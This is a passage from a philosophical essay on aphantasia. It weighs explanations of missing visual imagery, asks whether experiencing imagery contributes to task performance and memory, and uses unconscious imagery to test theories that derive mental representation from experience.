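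The missing priming is harder for Phillips to explain than he allows. He attributes it to a lack of colour imagery, since the patches in the rivalry experiments were red and green. But their stripes also ran in different directions, and spatial imagery should represent direction. In the experiment by Purkart and colleagues, participants had to judge the direction of the stripes, and people with aphantasia still showed no reliable priming. Phillips could reply that an abstract sense of direction is too unlike seeing to affect vision. That may be true, but the less a representation resembles seeing, the less reason there is to call it an image.

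It is also uncertain whether people with aphantasia *experience* their spatial imagery. Phillips thinks they do, and cites the questionnaire scores as evidence against Nanay's claim that their imagery is unconscious. But some of the spatial questions are about ability. Blomkvist gives the example "I am a good Tetris player", which someone could agree with without experiencing any imagery while playing. Her theory allows that people might solve spatial tasks with schematic knowledge that they don't experience as imagery. The items in Dean and Morris's study were more directly about images, but that study was not about aphantasia.

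If Phillips is right that the spatial imagery is conscious, aphantasia is not an example of imagery without experience, because people with aphantasia experience the imagery they use. If the spatial imagery is not conscious, his distinction explains which images are missing, and the remaining images would be schematic and unconscious. The evidence that people with aphantasia can represent layout is much stronger than the evidence on how they experience it.

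### Telling the explanations apart

Michel and colleagues propose using memory tasks to look for the gap between "yes" or "no" answers and forced choices that Azzopardi and Cowey found in the blindsight patient GY. A researcher could show people a scene and later ask, on some trials, whether a detail had been in it and, on others, which of two details had been. If people with aphantasia did better in forced choice than their "yes" or "no" answers predicted, and people with imagery did not, this would resemble blindsight. If people with aphantasia did only as well as predicted but said "yes" less often than people with imagery, they would only be more cautious. Neither result would show that they had remembered the detail as an image.

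An experiment could test what kind of representation people use by asking about details that are hard to put into words. Participants would see two unfamiliar objects in slightly different greens, at random positions, for a quarter of a second each. A few seconds later, without showing the objects again, the experimenter would ask either which was lighter or which was further left. Participants wouldn't know in advance which question to expect. Someone with only spatial imagery should do well on position and badly on shade, while someone with unconscious images of how things look should do well on both. The two questions would have to be equally hard for people with ordinary imagery, and the experimenter would have to ask after every trial whether participants had experienced any imagery.

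*Aphantasia as a window into unconscious internal processing* proposes a broader framework for studying the stages at which imagery becomes conscious. Since people with aphantasia differ so much, any of these tests might support different explanations for different people.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Different reporting | Normal pupil responses and priming; ratings that depend on the wording | Ratings stay at the lowest level after people see clear examples of what counts as an image |
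| Faulty introspection | Normal pupil responses and priming; better reports with practice | Reports do not change when people learn to attend to each image as they form it |
| Unconscious imagery (Nanay) | Good memory for shades; brain activity that resembles seeing | Good performance on layout but not on how things looked |
| Imagery blindsight (Michel and colleagues) | Forced choices better than "yes" or "no" answers predict; pupil responses return with incentives | The two kinds of answer agree, and payment makes no difference |
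| No imagery (Scholz) | Success only where words, facts or other strategies are enough | Good memory for brief, unfamiliar shades that are hard to name |
| Failed memory retrieval (Blomkvist) | Weak imagery together with poor recall of one's own past | Normal forced-choice memory for details of personal events |
| Spared spatial imagery (Phillips) | Good performance on layout but not on how things looked; reports of spatial imagery when asked | Equally good performance on both, or no experience of imagery during spatial tasks |

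## What the experience of imagery adds

Both flatmates count five windows, though one sees them in her mind's eye and the other says he sees nothing. She would probably say that she counts them by seeing them, but if he can manage without the experience, perhaps it does nothing for her either. Philosophers call something *epiphenomenal* if it accompanies a process without affecting it, as a steam train's whistle does nothing to pull the train. Sam Coleman (2025), in *Mental imagery and unconscious mental qualities*, describes the threat that conscious imagery is epiphenomenal in tasks like this one, and so a "cognitive luxury".

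The argument for this conclusion has two premises:

1. People without imagery experience do imagery tasks as well as people with it.
2. They do these tasks with the same representations.
3. So imagery experience contributes nothing to how well anyone does them.

Nanay nearly states the second premise when he writes that there are very few behavioural or neural differences between conscious and unconscious imagery. The fewer the differences, the less effect the experience of imagery seems to have.

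### Equal scores

The first premise is true of accuracy on many laboratory tasks, but people with aphantasia are sometimes slower. The woman whom Jacobs and colleagues tested also did worse when a task required high precision.

Researchers can also miss a real difference when their samples are small. With 20 people in each group and the usual threshold for significance, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. At that size, roughly 82% of the better group would score above the other group's average. Imagery experience could easily give people a smaller advantage than that.

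The tasks may also need very little detail. When philosophers discussed Phillips's draft online in 2012, Robert O'Shaughnessy brought up blindfold chess. A player must track where every piece stands, but could do so with a few dots in the right places, without picturing the battlements on a rook. He suggested that people might rotate shapes or count windows in the same way. Phillips agreed that reported imagery should predict performance only on tasks that benefit from a detailed image. A vivid image of a kitchen might help someone choose curtains, for example, but not count the windows.

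### The same representations

The second premise has less support. As Park argues, people can do some imagery tasks with words or rules. Scholz and colleagues also deny that the activity Chang and colleagues decoded in aphantasia is the kind that normally occurs in imagery.

The same evidence can't easily support both premises. If people with aphantasia do well because they use words, their scores support the first premise but count against the second. Someone could drop the second premise and claim only that nobody *needs* imagery experience for these tasks. That may well be true, but the experience could still help, just as a calculator helps people do long division even though they don't need one.

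### One result, two causes

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow for people who have the experience. The same alarm clock may wake a hearing person by ringing and a deaf person by shaking the pillow. The ringing still wakes the hearing person, even though the deaf person wakes without it. Similarly, both flatmates may have the same representation of their home. In her, it may produce an experience that she consults to count the windows, while in him it may guide the counting directly.

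Showing that the experience does nothing for her would require taking it away and leaving everything else unchanged. The closest real cases are people who lose their imagery. Phillips quotes the neurologist Russell Brain, who described two such people in 1954 and was surprised at "how little" the loss had affected abilities that seem to depend on imagery. But people who lose one method can fall back on another, so the fact that they kept these abilities doesn't show that the experience did nothing before they lost it.

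Equal scores can't show that the experience of imagery does nothing, but they also give no reason to think it does something. One reason to think so would be a task that people without the experience do worse.

### Drawing a room from memory

In *Quantifying Aphantasia through drawing*, Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues (2020) asked people to draw photographed scenes from memory and also to copy the photographs. According to the University of Chicago's *Can't draw a mental picture?*, 61 people with aphantasia and 52 with typical imagery took part, and almost 2,800 online volunteers scored the drawings.

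When drawing a picture from memory, people with aphantasia included fewer objects than people with imagery but got their places and sizes right. ScienceAlert reports that they also used less colour and more words, and that one of them wrote "window" instead of drawing one in detail. University of Westminster's *Individuals who cannot generate visual images show difficulties drawing details from memory* reports that the groups did not differ when they copied the picture. This makes it unlikely that people with aphantasia were just worse at drawing or made less effort.

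### Remembering and imagining events

Questionnaires suggest that people with aphantasia also remember their own lives differently. Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020), in *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, found that people with aphantasia rated their memories and the future events they imagined as less vivid. Low vividness is nearly the definition of aphantasia, so these ratings don't show that they remember less. Better evidence is that they describe past and imagined events in less detail, for which Phillips cites a 2022 study by Dawes and colleagues and the one by Milton and colleagues.

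Milton and colleagues asked people to imagine and describe scenes such as a tropical beach or a street market, and scored each description out of 54. The score partly measures the experience of imagery itself rather than what that experience contributes. Up to 28 points were for the description's content and 18 for how detailed a picture it created in the scorer's mind, but the other 8 came from participants' ratings of how present they felt in the scene and how well they could see it. A person who felt absent and saw nothing would lose all 8, or 15% of the total, even if her description was as rich as anyone's.

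Monzel, Leelaarporn and colleagues (2024), in *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia*, avoided this problem by counting different kinds of detail separately. They asked 14 people with lifelong aphantasia and 16 controls about five events from different periods of their lives. The interviewer let them talk, then encouraged them to add more, and finally asked about the time, the place, what they had perceived and how they had felt.

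Two raters who did not know each person's group separated *internal* details, which belong to the event itself, from *external* ones, such as general knowledge and other events. If someone describes a birthday party, the rain that fell as the guests arrived is internal, and the fact that her aunt is a good cook is external. People with aphantasia gave far fewer internal details. They gave fewer about what they perceived, and also fewer about what happened, when and where it happened, and how they felt. The groups did not differ reliably in how many external details they gave.

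The same people then lay in a scanner and saw cues such as "a party". They had 12 seconds to find and relive a memory. Both groups took a little over three seconds to find one, but controls called their memories vivid on 86% of trials, while people with aphantasia did so on 20%. While remembering, people with aphantasia had less activity than controls in the *hippocampus*, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for remembering events, and more in the visual cortex.

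In controls, activity in part of the visual cortex tended to fall when activity in the right hippocampus rose, but in people with aphantasia the two were almost unrelated. Monzel and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may normally suppress irrelevant activity in the visual cortex, which makes the faint signal of a remembered scene easier to detect. Without this suppression, the irrelevant activity might mask the signal.

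The study can't establish this idea, though it is attractive. fMRI is too slow to show which region influences the other, and the researchers say their small sample makes some of the differences in the hippocampus uncertain. They also can't tell whether the problem arises when people store an event, keep it in memory or try to retrieve it.

Evidence from blindness suggests that the *visual* part of the experience may not be what makes memories vivid. In *Missing images*, McCormick and Lange (2025) found seven studies of how blind people remember their lives. Most of those that measured how vividly or in how much detail people relived events found no difference between blind and sighted people. McCormick and Lange conclude that vivid memory depends on building a scene in the mind, which people can do from sounds and touch. But most of the studies were small, and nobody seems to have directly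 tested how people blind from birth construct scenes.

### Remembering less or reporting less

Michel and colleagues think that people with aphantasia may store as much as others and report less of it. Phillips agrees that drawings and interviews can't rule this out, because people decide what to include. For example, two people might both remember a bed and a lamp from a photograph, and both have a vague idea that there was a rug and a clock. The photograph showed a rug but no clock. If one person draws all four things and the other draws only the bed and the lamp, the first drawing has one more correct object, the rug, and one more false one, the clock, although both people remember the same amount.

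People with aphantasia showed this pattern, drawing fewer objects than the controls and making fewer false additions. Bainbridge explains the missing errors differently, suggesting that people with aphantasia may remember the scene in words and that this protects them from false memories. Their performance when copying the picture doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because people don't have to be cautious about objects they can see.

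Eyewitness reports are ambiguous in the same way. In *Real-world implications of aphantasia*, Dando and colleagues (2023) found that witnesses with aphantasia gave less complete accounts (30% less information, according to Phillips) but were no less accurate. This could mean that they left out whatever they were unsure of, or that they remembered less and didn't guess.

The results of the interviews about people's lives are harder to explain by caution. If people with aphantasia were just less forthcoming, they should have given fewer external details too, and they did not. They may have been cautious only about details they would need to picture, which would fit their lower confidence in their memories, but this doesn't obviously explain why they also said less about how they felt. However, nobody could check whether the controls' extra details were true, and someone who vividly pictures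 an old birthday party may add a tablecloth that was never there.

Forced-choice tests avoid the problem of cautious answers, but the existing ones are weak evidence that the memories are intact. Some were too easy, and Blomkvist points out that people waited only seconds or minutes before answering, whereas the interviews were about events from years earlier. Still, Phillips thinks the lack of differences on these tests suggests that any weakness in short-term memory is modest.

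People with aphantasia may also find recognition easier than recall for reasons unrelated to caution. The University of Westminster reports no difference in how well the groups recognised the pictures from the drawing study. As Phillips notes, people may store the look of a scene normally and recognise it when they see it again, but be unable to use that memory to form an image. They would then lack an ability even though their memories were intact, much as you may fail to recall an actor's name but recognise it when you hear it.

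Experimenters could test for caution by asking everyone to draw the same number of objects, guessing if necessary. If people with aphantasia got as many right as the others, caution would explain the earlier difference. If they got fewer right, they would either have stored less or be less able to retrieve what they stored without a mental image.

Even if people with aphantasia do remember less, that would not show that the *experience* of imagery helps people remember. Their pupils don't respond to imagined light, which suggests that they may lack a visual representation as well as the experience, and the missing representation could be why they remember less. To find out what the experience itself adds, researchers would need to compare people who have the same representation and differ only in whether they experience it. Nobody has yet shown that people with and without aphantasia differ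 only in this way.

### A transparent piano

Phillips proposes in *Lack of imagination* that everyone does imagery tasks with the same non-conscious imagery, whether or not they also have conscious imagery. He has two replies to the natural objection that this leaves consciousness with no role. The first is that conscious imagery may matter outside imagery tasks, in which case the studies of memory would be relevant. The second is that consciousness in general might still be important even if conscious imagery explained nothing. He argues that, on one attractive account of why conscious perception matters, conscious imagery lacks the same importance. The two might differ because seeing your keys on the table can tell you where they are, while picturing them there can't unless you already know.

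In the discussion of the draft, Liz Irvine doubted that being able to report one's imagery had to be useful. Phillips agreed, and compared it to making a piano transparent. You could then describe how the hammers produce the sound, but this might not help the pianist. The comparison works only if the experience gives people a view of a process that would run the same without it, as a piano works the same whether or not it is transparent. People who say they *use* their images would deny this.

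Declan Smithies raised the possibility that experience gives people a reason to trust their answers. If people really have no conscious imagery, he said, he would be inclined to compare them to people with blindsight. They would have no introspective access to the information behind their answers, so they would presumably feel that they were guessing. They might learn that their guesses are usually right, but they would then be relying on their track record. Smithies had doubts about this comparison because he suspected that many people who deny having imagery are wrong. The comparison also fits aphantasia badly, since the flatmate who sees nothing doesn't feel that he is guessing.

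Phillips now prefers a different explanation of aphantasia. In *Aphantasia reimagined*, he includes his earlier proposal among those that fail to explain the missing pupil responses and priming. If people with aphantasia consciously use spatial imagery, as he now believes, their success at rotating shapes is not an example of success without experiencing imagery.

### Qualities without awareness

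Coleman thinks conscious imagery can still play a role in these tasks even if other people do them with unconscious imagery. He argues that a conscious image helps with a task because of its *mental qualities*, such as the redness of an imagined apple, and that an unconscious image has such qualities too, though the person isn't aware of them.

When the flatmate who experiences imagery pictures the kitchen, the window looks bright against the wall, which makes it easy for her to pick out and count. On Coleman's view, the other flatmate's image may also have a bright patch against a darker one, and the patch may help him in the same way, though he is not aware of it. If so, both count correctly because of qualities in their images, and the brightness she experiences does help her count.

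Coleman objects that rival views give up either the causal relevance of conscious imagery or our introspective access to it. Schwitzgebel gives up introspective access if he says that people who deny having images are wrong about their own experience. Phillips's earlier view and Nanay's accept these denials, but say that unconscious representations play imagery's causal role in people who report no imagery. If the same representations play that role in everyone else, conscious imagery seems causally irrelevant. Coleman wants both flatmates to be right, the one who says he is aware of no image and the one who says her image helped.

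Coleman has argued in other work that a mental state can have a quality such as redness without being conscious. Many philosophers would say this is impossible, because they think redness just is what an experience is like. *Quotational higher-order thought theory* (Coleman 2015) offers an account of how a quality becomes conscious. It starts from *higher-order* theories, which hold that a state is conscious when its owner represents it in another mental state. Coleman objects that in the main versions, the second state generates the qualities we are aware of, so we are never really aware of the first. He suggests instead that the second state "quotes" the quality. The sentence "'Paris' has five letters" contains the word it is about, and similarly, awareness of redness would contain the redness itself. The redness could also occur without being quoted, in which case we would not be aware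 of it.

Coleman, in *An Argument for Unconscious Mental Qualities*, also appeals to how conscious qualities seem to affect behaviour. Pain makes us pull away, and itches make us scratch. If qualities explain such behaviour when we are aware of them, similar behaviour without awareness gives some reason to think the same qualities are causing it.

If the bright patch has the same effects whether or not anyone is aware of it, then the quality is useful, but awareness of it may be unnecessary. Coleman can reply that people who say their image helped have this quality in mind, so they are right that it helped. But the proposal still doesn't explain what being *conscious* of an image adds.

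It is also unclear what unconscious representations gain from having qualities. Nanay can say that the flatmate finds the window because his visual system represents a bright area next to a dark one, and that this explanation is enough. For Coleman's view to be better, the redness or brightness would have to do something that representing red or bright things does not.

The missing pupil response is awkward for Coleman too. A quality that works the same way with or without awareness should have the same side effects, so an unconscious image of a bright triangle should make the pupils shrink. In Kay and colleagues' experiment, people with aphantasia showed no significant response of this kind. Coleman could say that their unconscious images have qualities of shape and position but not of brightness. That would still explain how they rotate shapes, but the flatmate could not be using a bright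 patch to find his windows.

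## Whether representation depends on experience

If the flatmate who sees nothing in his mind's eye counts his windows with an image he doesn't experience, something must make it an image of windows rather than doors. The other flatmate's image may be of windows because she seems to see windows, but that can't explain what his image represents. Some philosophers think that nothing in his head could represent windows without some connection to an experience, because all mental representation ultimately comes from experience.

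### Experience as the source of content

Philosophers use the word *intentionality* for the way mental states are about things, and they call the view that it comes from experience the *phenomenal intentionality theory*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), whose two authors both defend the theory, distinguishes a strong, a moderate and a weak version:

- **Strong:** a state represents something only if it does so just by being an experience, as seeing a red cube is enough to represent a red cube.
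- **Moderate:** other states can represent things too, but they get their content at least partly from experiences.
- **Weak:** some states represent things just by being experiences, and others may represent things without any help from experience.

You believe that grass is green even when you are asleep or thinking about something else, and at those times the belief isn't an experience. Angela Mendelovici, who defends the strong version, accepts that such a belief doesn't really represent anything. On the moderate version, which most supporters prefer, the belief represents green grass because of its connection to experiences, such as consciously thinking about grass. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel says that intentionality enters the world with experience and can then be "passed around" to things like words and pictures.

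Brian Loar, an early defender of the theory, supported it with the example of a brain in a vat that receives from a computer exactly the signals your brain gets from your body. When you believe you are lying on a beach, the brain in the vat seems to believe the same about itself, although it has never been near a beach. This is hard to explain if representing a beach consists in having the right causal links to beaches. But the brain shares your internal workings as well as your experiences, so the example doesn't show which of these gives its thoughts their content. Loar needed a separate argument that internal workings are not enough.

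Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that any two creatures with the same experiences throughout their lives would also share many beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this supports only the weak version, because even if experiences bring a lot of content with them, other states might have content of their own.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The main argument for the stronger versions is that causal relations alone do not seem to determine content. Whenever a rabbit causes activity in your brain, so does a collection of attached rabbit parts. According to the argument, a Martian who knew every physical fact about you and your surroundings could not tell which of the two you were thinking about. Yet you seem to think about rabbits, not attached rabbit parts.

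Saul Kripke described a similar problem about arithmetic. He invented a rule, "quus", that gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If you have never added a number as large as 57, all your past sums fit both rules. You would say that 68 plus 57 is 125, which seems to rule out quus. But if we replaced the cutoff of 57 with a number too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, nothing you have done or would do would distinguish the two rules.

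Supporters of the phenomenal intentionality theory say that experience determines what you mean, because thinking about rabbits is a different experience from thinking about their attached parts. This is controversial. A mental picture of a rabbit is also a picture of attached rabbit parts, so the difference can't lie in the picture. It must lie in what philosophers call *cognitive phenomenology*, which is what it is like to think a thought over and above any images, words or feelings that come with it. Loar himself limited phenomenal intentionality to perception and other sensory states, so he couldn't use the argument in this form.

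The argument also implies a form of dualism, which many philosophers would reject. If the physical facts don't determine what you are thinking about, but your experience does, then the physical facts don't determine your experience either. Adam Pautz, who is sympathetic to the theory, criticises the argument for this reason. Pitt, in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, accepts a milder consequence, that a reductive explanation of intentionality requires a reductive explanation of consciousness.

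### Searle's connection principle

John Searle argued in the early 1990s that unconscious states depend on conscious ones in a more specific way. He started from the fact that we always represent a thing in some particular way. Lois Lane can admire Superman without admiring Clark Kent, although they are the same man. Searle called the way a state represents its object its *aspectual shape*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of his argument:

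1. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have aspectual shapes.
3. So every intentional state is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

Searle called the conclusion the *connection principle*. It allows for ordinary unconscious beliefs, such as your belief that grass is green, because you would think it consciously if someone asked. It rules out much of what cognitive scientists call unconscious representation, such as the early stages of visual processing, because nobody can bring those to mind.

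Robert Van Gulick objected to the second premise. He argued that Searle had built consciousness into the notion of aspectual shape. On a more neutral understanding, he argued, unconscious states could have aspectual shapes too. This seems right for images at least. One state might represent a solid from the left and another the same solid from the right. If the two states lead a person to different answers, they represent the solid in different ways, whether or not the person experiences either.

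### Information and biological function

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain representation without mentioning experience. Dretske started from information. A tree's rings carry information about its age because the number of rings depends on the number of years. But information alone doesn't allow for mistakes. If a strange summer produces an extra ring, the rings don't misrepresent the tree's age. Dretske therefore added that a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. A stuck fuel gauge misrepresents the petrol because its function is to show how much there is. Mental states get their functions from evolution or learning rather than a designer.

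Millikan also appeals to function, but she begins with the processes that use a representation. Roughly, a state represents whatever must be true for those processes to succeed in the way evolution selected them for. When a bee's dance sends other bees north, they find nectar only if it is there, so the dance represents nectar to the north.

Functions can be indeterminate too. The needle of a fuel gauge moves with the amount of petrol, but also with the height of a float in the tank. We know its function is to show the amount of petrol because we know what its designers intended. Evolved states had no designer, so if two conditions always occurred together in an animal's evolutionary past, it is hard to say which one a state has the function of representing. Defenders of these theories can look for further facts that decide the matter, or accept that the content of some states isn't fully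 determinate.

The two approaches are compatible in principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all representation could come from experience while experience itself consisted in tracking things in the world. Dretske tried to explain experience in terms of representation. But philosophers who explain representation in terms of experience usually treat experience as more basic, and unconscious imagery seems to be a counterexample to this view.

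### The argument from unconscious imagery

The argument against dependence has two premises:

1. Some imagistic representations are not experienced.
2. Their content does not come from any experience.
3. So representation does not depend on experience.

If the first premise is true, the strong version of the phenomenal intentionality theory is false. The moderate version is false only if the second premise is also true. The weak version is consistent with both premises. All three versions are about mental states that actually exist, so a counterexample must be an unexperienced image that someone actually has, not just one that someone could have.

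Whether representation depends on experience is still in dispute. *A Neural Model of Conscious Mental Imagery and Aphantasia* starts from the finding that people with aphantasia can reactivate their visual cortex in imagery tasks. But Scholz denies that they have unconscious imagery, and they may be using some other method to do the tasks. Krempel (2023) reports in *Aphantasia, Unsymbolized Thinking and Conscious Thought* that MX, who lost his imagery after a heart procedure, said he did a rotation task by trying to match individual blocks and angles by eye.

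Suppose that a man who has never had a mental image, awake or asleep, nevertheless turns shapes in his head. He looks at two drawings of a solid made of cubes, one showing the solid rotated 90° from its position in the other. His brain goes through a series of states that represent the solid at the angles in between, and he correctly answers that the drawings show the same solid. Halfway through, he is in a state that represents the solid at 45°, although neither drawing shows it at that angle and he doesn't experience it that way.

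Someone who accepts the second premise should be able to say where the content of this 45° state comes from. If the state is of the same type as the one he would be in if he saw the solid at 45°, Dretske can say that states of this type have the function of indicating that angle. But Chang and colleagues found that a decoder trained on seeing failed when applied to attempted imagery in people with aphantasia. If the man's unexperienced states differ in type from those he has when seeing, they may never have carried information about a solid in front of him. Millikan's approach is more promising in that case. On her account, the state represents the solid at 45° because the process that compares the shapes gives correct answers only if it uses the state as a representation of the solid at that angle.

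Defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory have several ways to respond.

### Information without representation

One option is to say that the 45° state only carries information, as tree rings do, and doesn't represent anything. Searle took this view of most of the unconscious states that cognitive scientists talk about, and thought it put him in conflict with cognitive science. Mendelovici takes a similar view but sees no conflict. She argues everyone can agree that these states have causal roles, track things in the world and involve no experience, and that it is useful to treat them *as if* they represented something. Voltolini (2024), in *Being an Experience as the Mark of the Mental*, goes further and accepts that internal states without phenomenal awareness are not even mental.

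The difficulty is that the man can make mistakes. Suppose he turns the solid 10° too far, finds that it doesn't line up with the other one, and wrongly answers "different". The natural explanation is that he represented the solid at the wrong angle. Mendelovici could reply that something in the man's brain malfunctioned, just as a heart can malfunction without misrepresenting anything. But a psychologist would have to mention the angle to explain why he gave this particular answer, whereas a heart attack can be explained without assuming that the heart represents anything.

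Mendelovici can allow the psychologist to talk about the angle as long as it is only "as if" content. She then has to accept that the same explanation is literally true of a person who visualises and only a useful fiction about the man who doesn't, even if they make the same mistakes and take the same time. And if "as if" content explains everything that real content would explain, the disagreement may be mostly about which states to describe with the word "represent". *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, a blog post, treats the phenomenal intentionality theory as a nonstarter as a general account because so much intentionality is unconscious. That argument is too quick, because Mendelovici disputes that unconscious states have intentionality.

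### Images that could become conscious

Another reply is Searle's connection principle, on which an unexperienced state counts as representing if it could become conscious. This works well for beliefs. It also works for a person who usually visualises but is too busy to notice an image, because she would experience the image if she paid attention.

Searle's principle is much harder to apply to the man who has never had an image. No amount of attention or effort makes him experience the solid at 45°. One could say that he would experience it if his brain were connected differently, but with enough changes to the brain, almost any state in it might become conscious. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this kind of objection against Searle, arguing that no definition of "potentially conscious" makes his principle both plausible and strong enough to threaten cognitive science.

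Searle could point out that the man would consciously see the solid at 45° if somebody showed him a drawing of it. But that is a disposition of his visual system, and he would have it even if he had never formed the 45° state. He is also disposed to think consciously, "They're the same." The 45° state helps cause this thought, but the thought isn't about any angle, so the thought can't explain why the state represents 45° and not 50°.

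Searle's principle also makes content depend on things that seem irrelevant to it. Many people with aphantasia dream in images. Suppose two people rotate shapes in exactly the same way without experiencing it, but only one sometimes sees such shapes in dreams. On the principle, perhaps only the dreamer represents the solid at 45°. Or suppose someone loses the ability to experience images but keeps the underlying states, which still guide his answers as before. By the same principle, those states would have stopped representing anything when he lost the experience.

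### Borrowed content

Moderate versions of the theory allow the 45° state to represent the solid even if it could never become conscious, as long as it gets its content from conscious states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Loar, as well as Horgan and Tienson, thinks that non-experiential states can get content from their functional relations to experiences. The man in the example has plenty of relevant experiences. He consciously sees both drawings and consciously judges that they match, and he has spent his life watching real objects turn.

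This reply casts doubt on the second premise, but getting content from an experience is different from needing the experience to learn a skill. A photocopy of a map shows an island because the original does. A cartographer may have needed years of schooling to draw a new map, but the map doesn't get its content from her schooling. The man's 45° state is a little like both maps. The shape of the solid comes from the drawings he saw, but his brain worked out the angle. His experiences may have been necessary for him to acquire the skill without being what makes the state represent 45°.

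A defender might answer that the angle is also borrowed from earlier experience, because the subject has often seen things at 45°. That may be so, but the defender still has to explain why the *experience* matters, and not just the visual processing that went with it. If the processing alone would have given the later state the same role in the subject's brain, a follower of Dretske or Millikan can explain the content without mentioning experience. The defender can appeal again to the indeterminacy of causal relations, but that brings back the dispute about rabbits and their parts, which aphantasia doesn't settle.

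David Bourget defends borrowing with a thought experiment in which we take the low-level systems behind unconscious states out of the organism. He argues that they then don't seem to represent anything. For example, a piece of brain tissue that rotates shapes may not seem to represent a solid if it is kept alive on its own, with nobody to use its results. Millikan could agree, because nothing uses the tissue's states any more. The example shows at most that the tissue needs the rest of the organism in order to represent, and that need not include the organism's experiences.

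On Kriegel's account of borrowing, an unconscious state represents whatever an ideal interpreter would be disposed to say it represents. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows all the facts about the world except those about borrowed content. The content comes from the interpreter's own conscious thoughts and doesn't require any connection to the man's experiences. Given the man's response times, answers and brain activity, the interpreter would presumably say that the man is representing the solid at 45°.

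This gives the right result for the man, but it is hard to see what the interpreter adds. If the facts about his brain and behaviour make "45°" the correct interpretation, they seem to be enough for the state to represent 45° without an interpreter. If those facts leave several interpretations open, a perfectly rational interpreter has no reason to choose one over the others, and the content is again indeterminate. The state also helps to cause his answer, so it is odd for its content to depend on the thoughts of someone who doesn't exist.

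The replies that rely on the man's own experiences are more plausible, but they make the theory harder to test. Everyone with aphantasia has conscious experiences of some kind, so a defender can always point to some that an unconscious image's content might have derived from.

### Experience without awareness

Another reply is that the 45° state does have phenomenal character. Bourget and David Pitt suggest that some states we call unconscious may be phenomenal states that we aren't aware of. If the 45° state is one of them, its phenomenal character fixes its content, and even the strong version of the theory can allow the man to represent the solid.

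Coleman (2022) develops a related view in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*. He accepts that mental states are essentially about things, that this aboutness comes from mental qualities, and that some mental states are unconscious. He concludes that there must be unconscious mental qualities. To make this easier to imagine, he borrows a comparison with a reel of film, whose colours are there even when no projector shines light through them.

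Several philosophers have argued that unconscious qualities are impossible. Galen Strawson compares a quality without consciousness to a branch's bend existing without the branch. Coleman replies that things other than branches can bend, and that the comparison assumes the disputed claim that qualities can only be features of consciousness. Searle says that unconscious qualities would commit us to dualism because the unconscious brain contains only neurophysiological processes. But Searle thinks that conscious qualities are features of the brain, and Coleman finds no reason in Searle's work why unconscious ones couldn't be as well.

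These answers make it harder to rule out unconscious qualities, but they don't show that there are any. The phenomenal intentionality theory is attractive partly because we seem to know from our own case what an experience represents, such as a red cube. We can't know in this way what a quality represents if nobody is aware of it. It also isn't clear, as with the flatmate's unconscious image of a window, what the quality would do that representation alone doesn't.

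Coleman's version of the theory is also weaker than it sounds. When a philosopher says that all representation comes from experience, we expect her to mean the sort of thing that is missing when someone says he has no image of the solid. Coleman holds that content comes from qualities that can exist without consciousness, so he agrees that representation doesn't require experience in that sense. Bourget and Pitt could reject the first premise by insisting that the man has a phenomenal state without knowing it. This would avoid the counterexample, but they would also have to say that his sincere report leaves out part of his experience.

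### Does conscious thought need images?

Some philosophers make the narrower claim that *conscious thought* depends on sensory imagery. Aristotle said that thought requires images, and Peter Carruthers and Jesse Prinz have defended versions of the idea more recently. When you consciously think that snow is white, you may picture a white field or hear the words "snow is white" in your head. On their view, you couldn't think it consciously without some such imagery. Thinking about more abstract things, such as a tax return, mostly involves inner speech, which they also count as imagery.

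Lennon, in *What can aphantasia tell us about conscious thought?*, calls this the sensory constraint, and gives a short argument against it:

1. People with aphantasia have some thoughts without any sensory imagery that could make up the experience of thinking them.
2. These thoughts are phenomenally conscious.
3. So some phenomenally conscious thoughts occur without sensory imagery.

Lennon supports the first premise with aphantasic people's low VVIQ scores, the way they count windows, and a brain scan of an aphantasic person who used mostly frontal areas when asked to imagine something. This evidence is nearly all about vision. People who see nothing in their mind's eye may still talk to themselves in their heads, and on Prinz's view that would be enough.

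Krempel addresses this by focusing on *total* aphantasia, the absence of imagery in every sense. She cites a study in which 34% of people with aphantasia reported total aphantasia. Such people presumably don't hear an inner voice. Some of them say they sometimes think in words without hearing them, and one describes "'unheard' words that carry thoughts". Krempel suggests they may become aware of the words before their brains produce an imagined sound.

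A defender of the constraint could say that these unheard words involve faint imagined sounds, or faint sensations of moving the mouth. Krempel replies that people with aphantasia often report weak imagery of movement too. She acknowledges that objective tests of aphantasia have focused on vision, and that researchers need to study imagined sound and inner speech further. This is a gap in the evidence, because the absence of pupil responses and rivalry priming supports people's reports about their visual imagery but not about their inner voice.

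### Thoughts without words or pictures

People who have imagery also report thoughts without it. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that goes off at random during the day and asks them to note what they were experiencing at that moment. Interviewers later help them describe it. Krempel reports that in a study of 30 people, 22% of the sampled experiences included thoughts without words, images or other symbols, and 22 of the 30 people had at least one such thought. Inner speech was only slightly more common, at 26%. One participant, Abigail, was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck, and reported no words or pictures.

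Carruthers suggests that Abigail may have said the question to herself just before the beep, then inferred what she was wondering and reported this belief about herself. Nobody can check what happened before the beep. But as Krempel points out, Abigail still had the belief, and could report it, after the supposed words had gone. If she wasn't experiencing any imagery at that moment, she had access to a thought without an image.

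Carruthers and Prinz also argue from attention. They think that a state must receive attention to become conscious, and that the brain can direct attention only to sensory areas. Krempel objects that people in the experiments they cite were told to attend to things they could see or hear. Sensory areas would be active in those tasks anyway, so the results don't show that people can't attend to a nonsensory thought.

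### Access and feeling in thought

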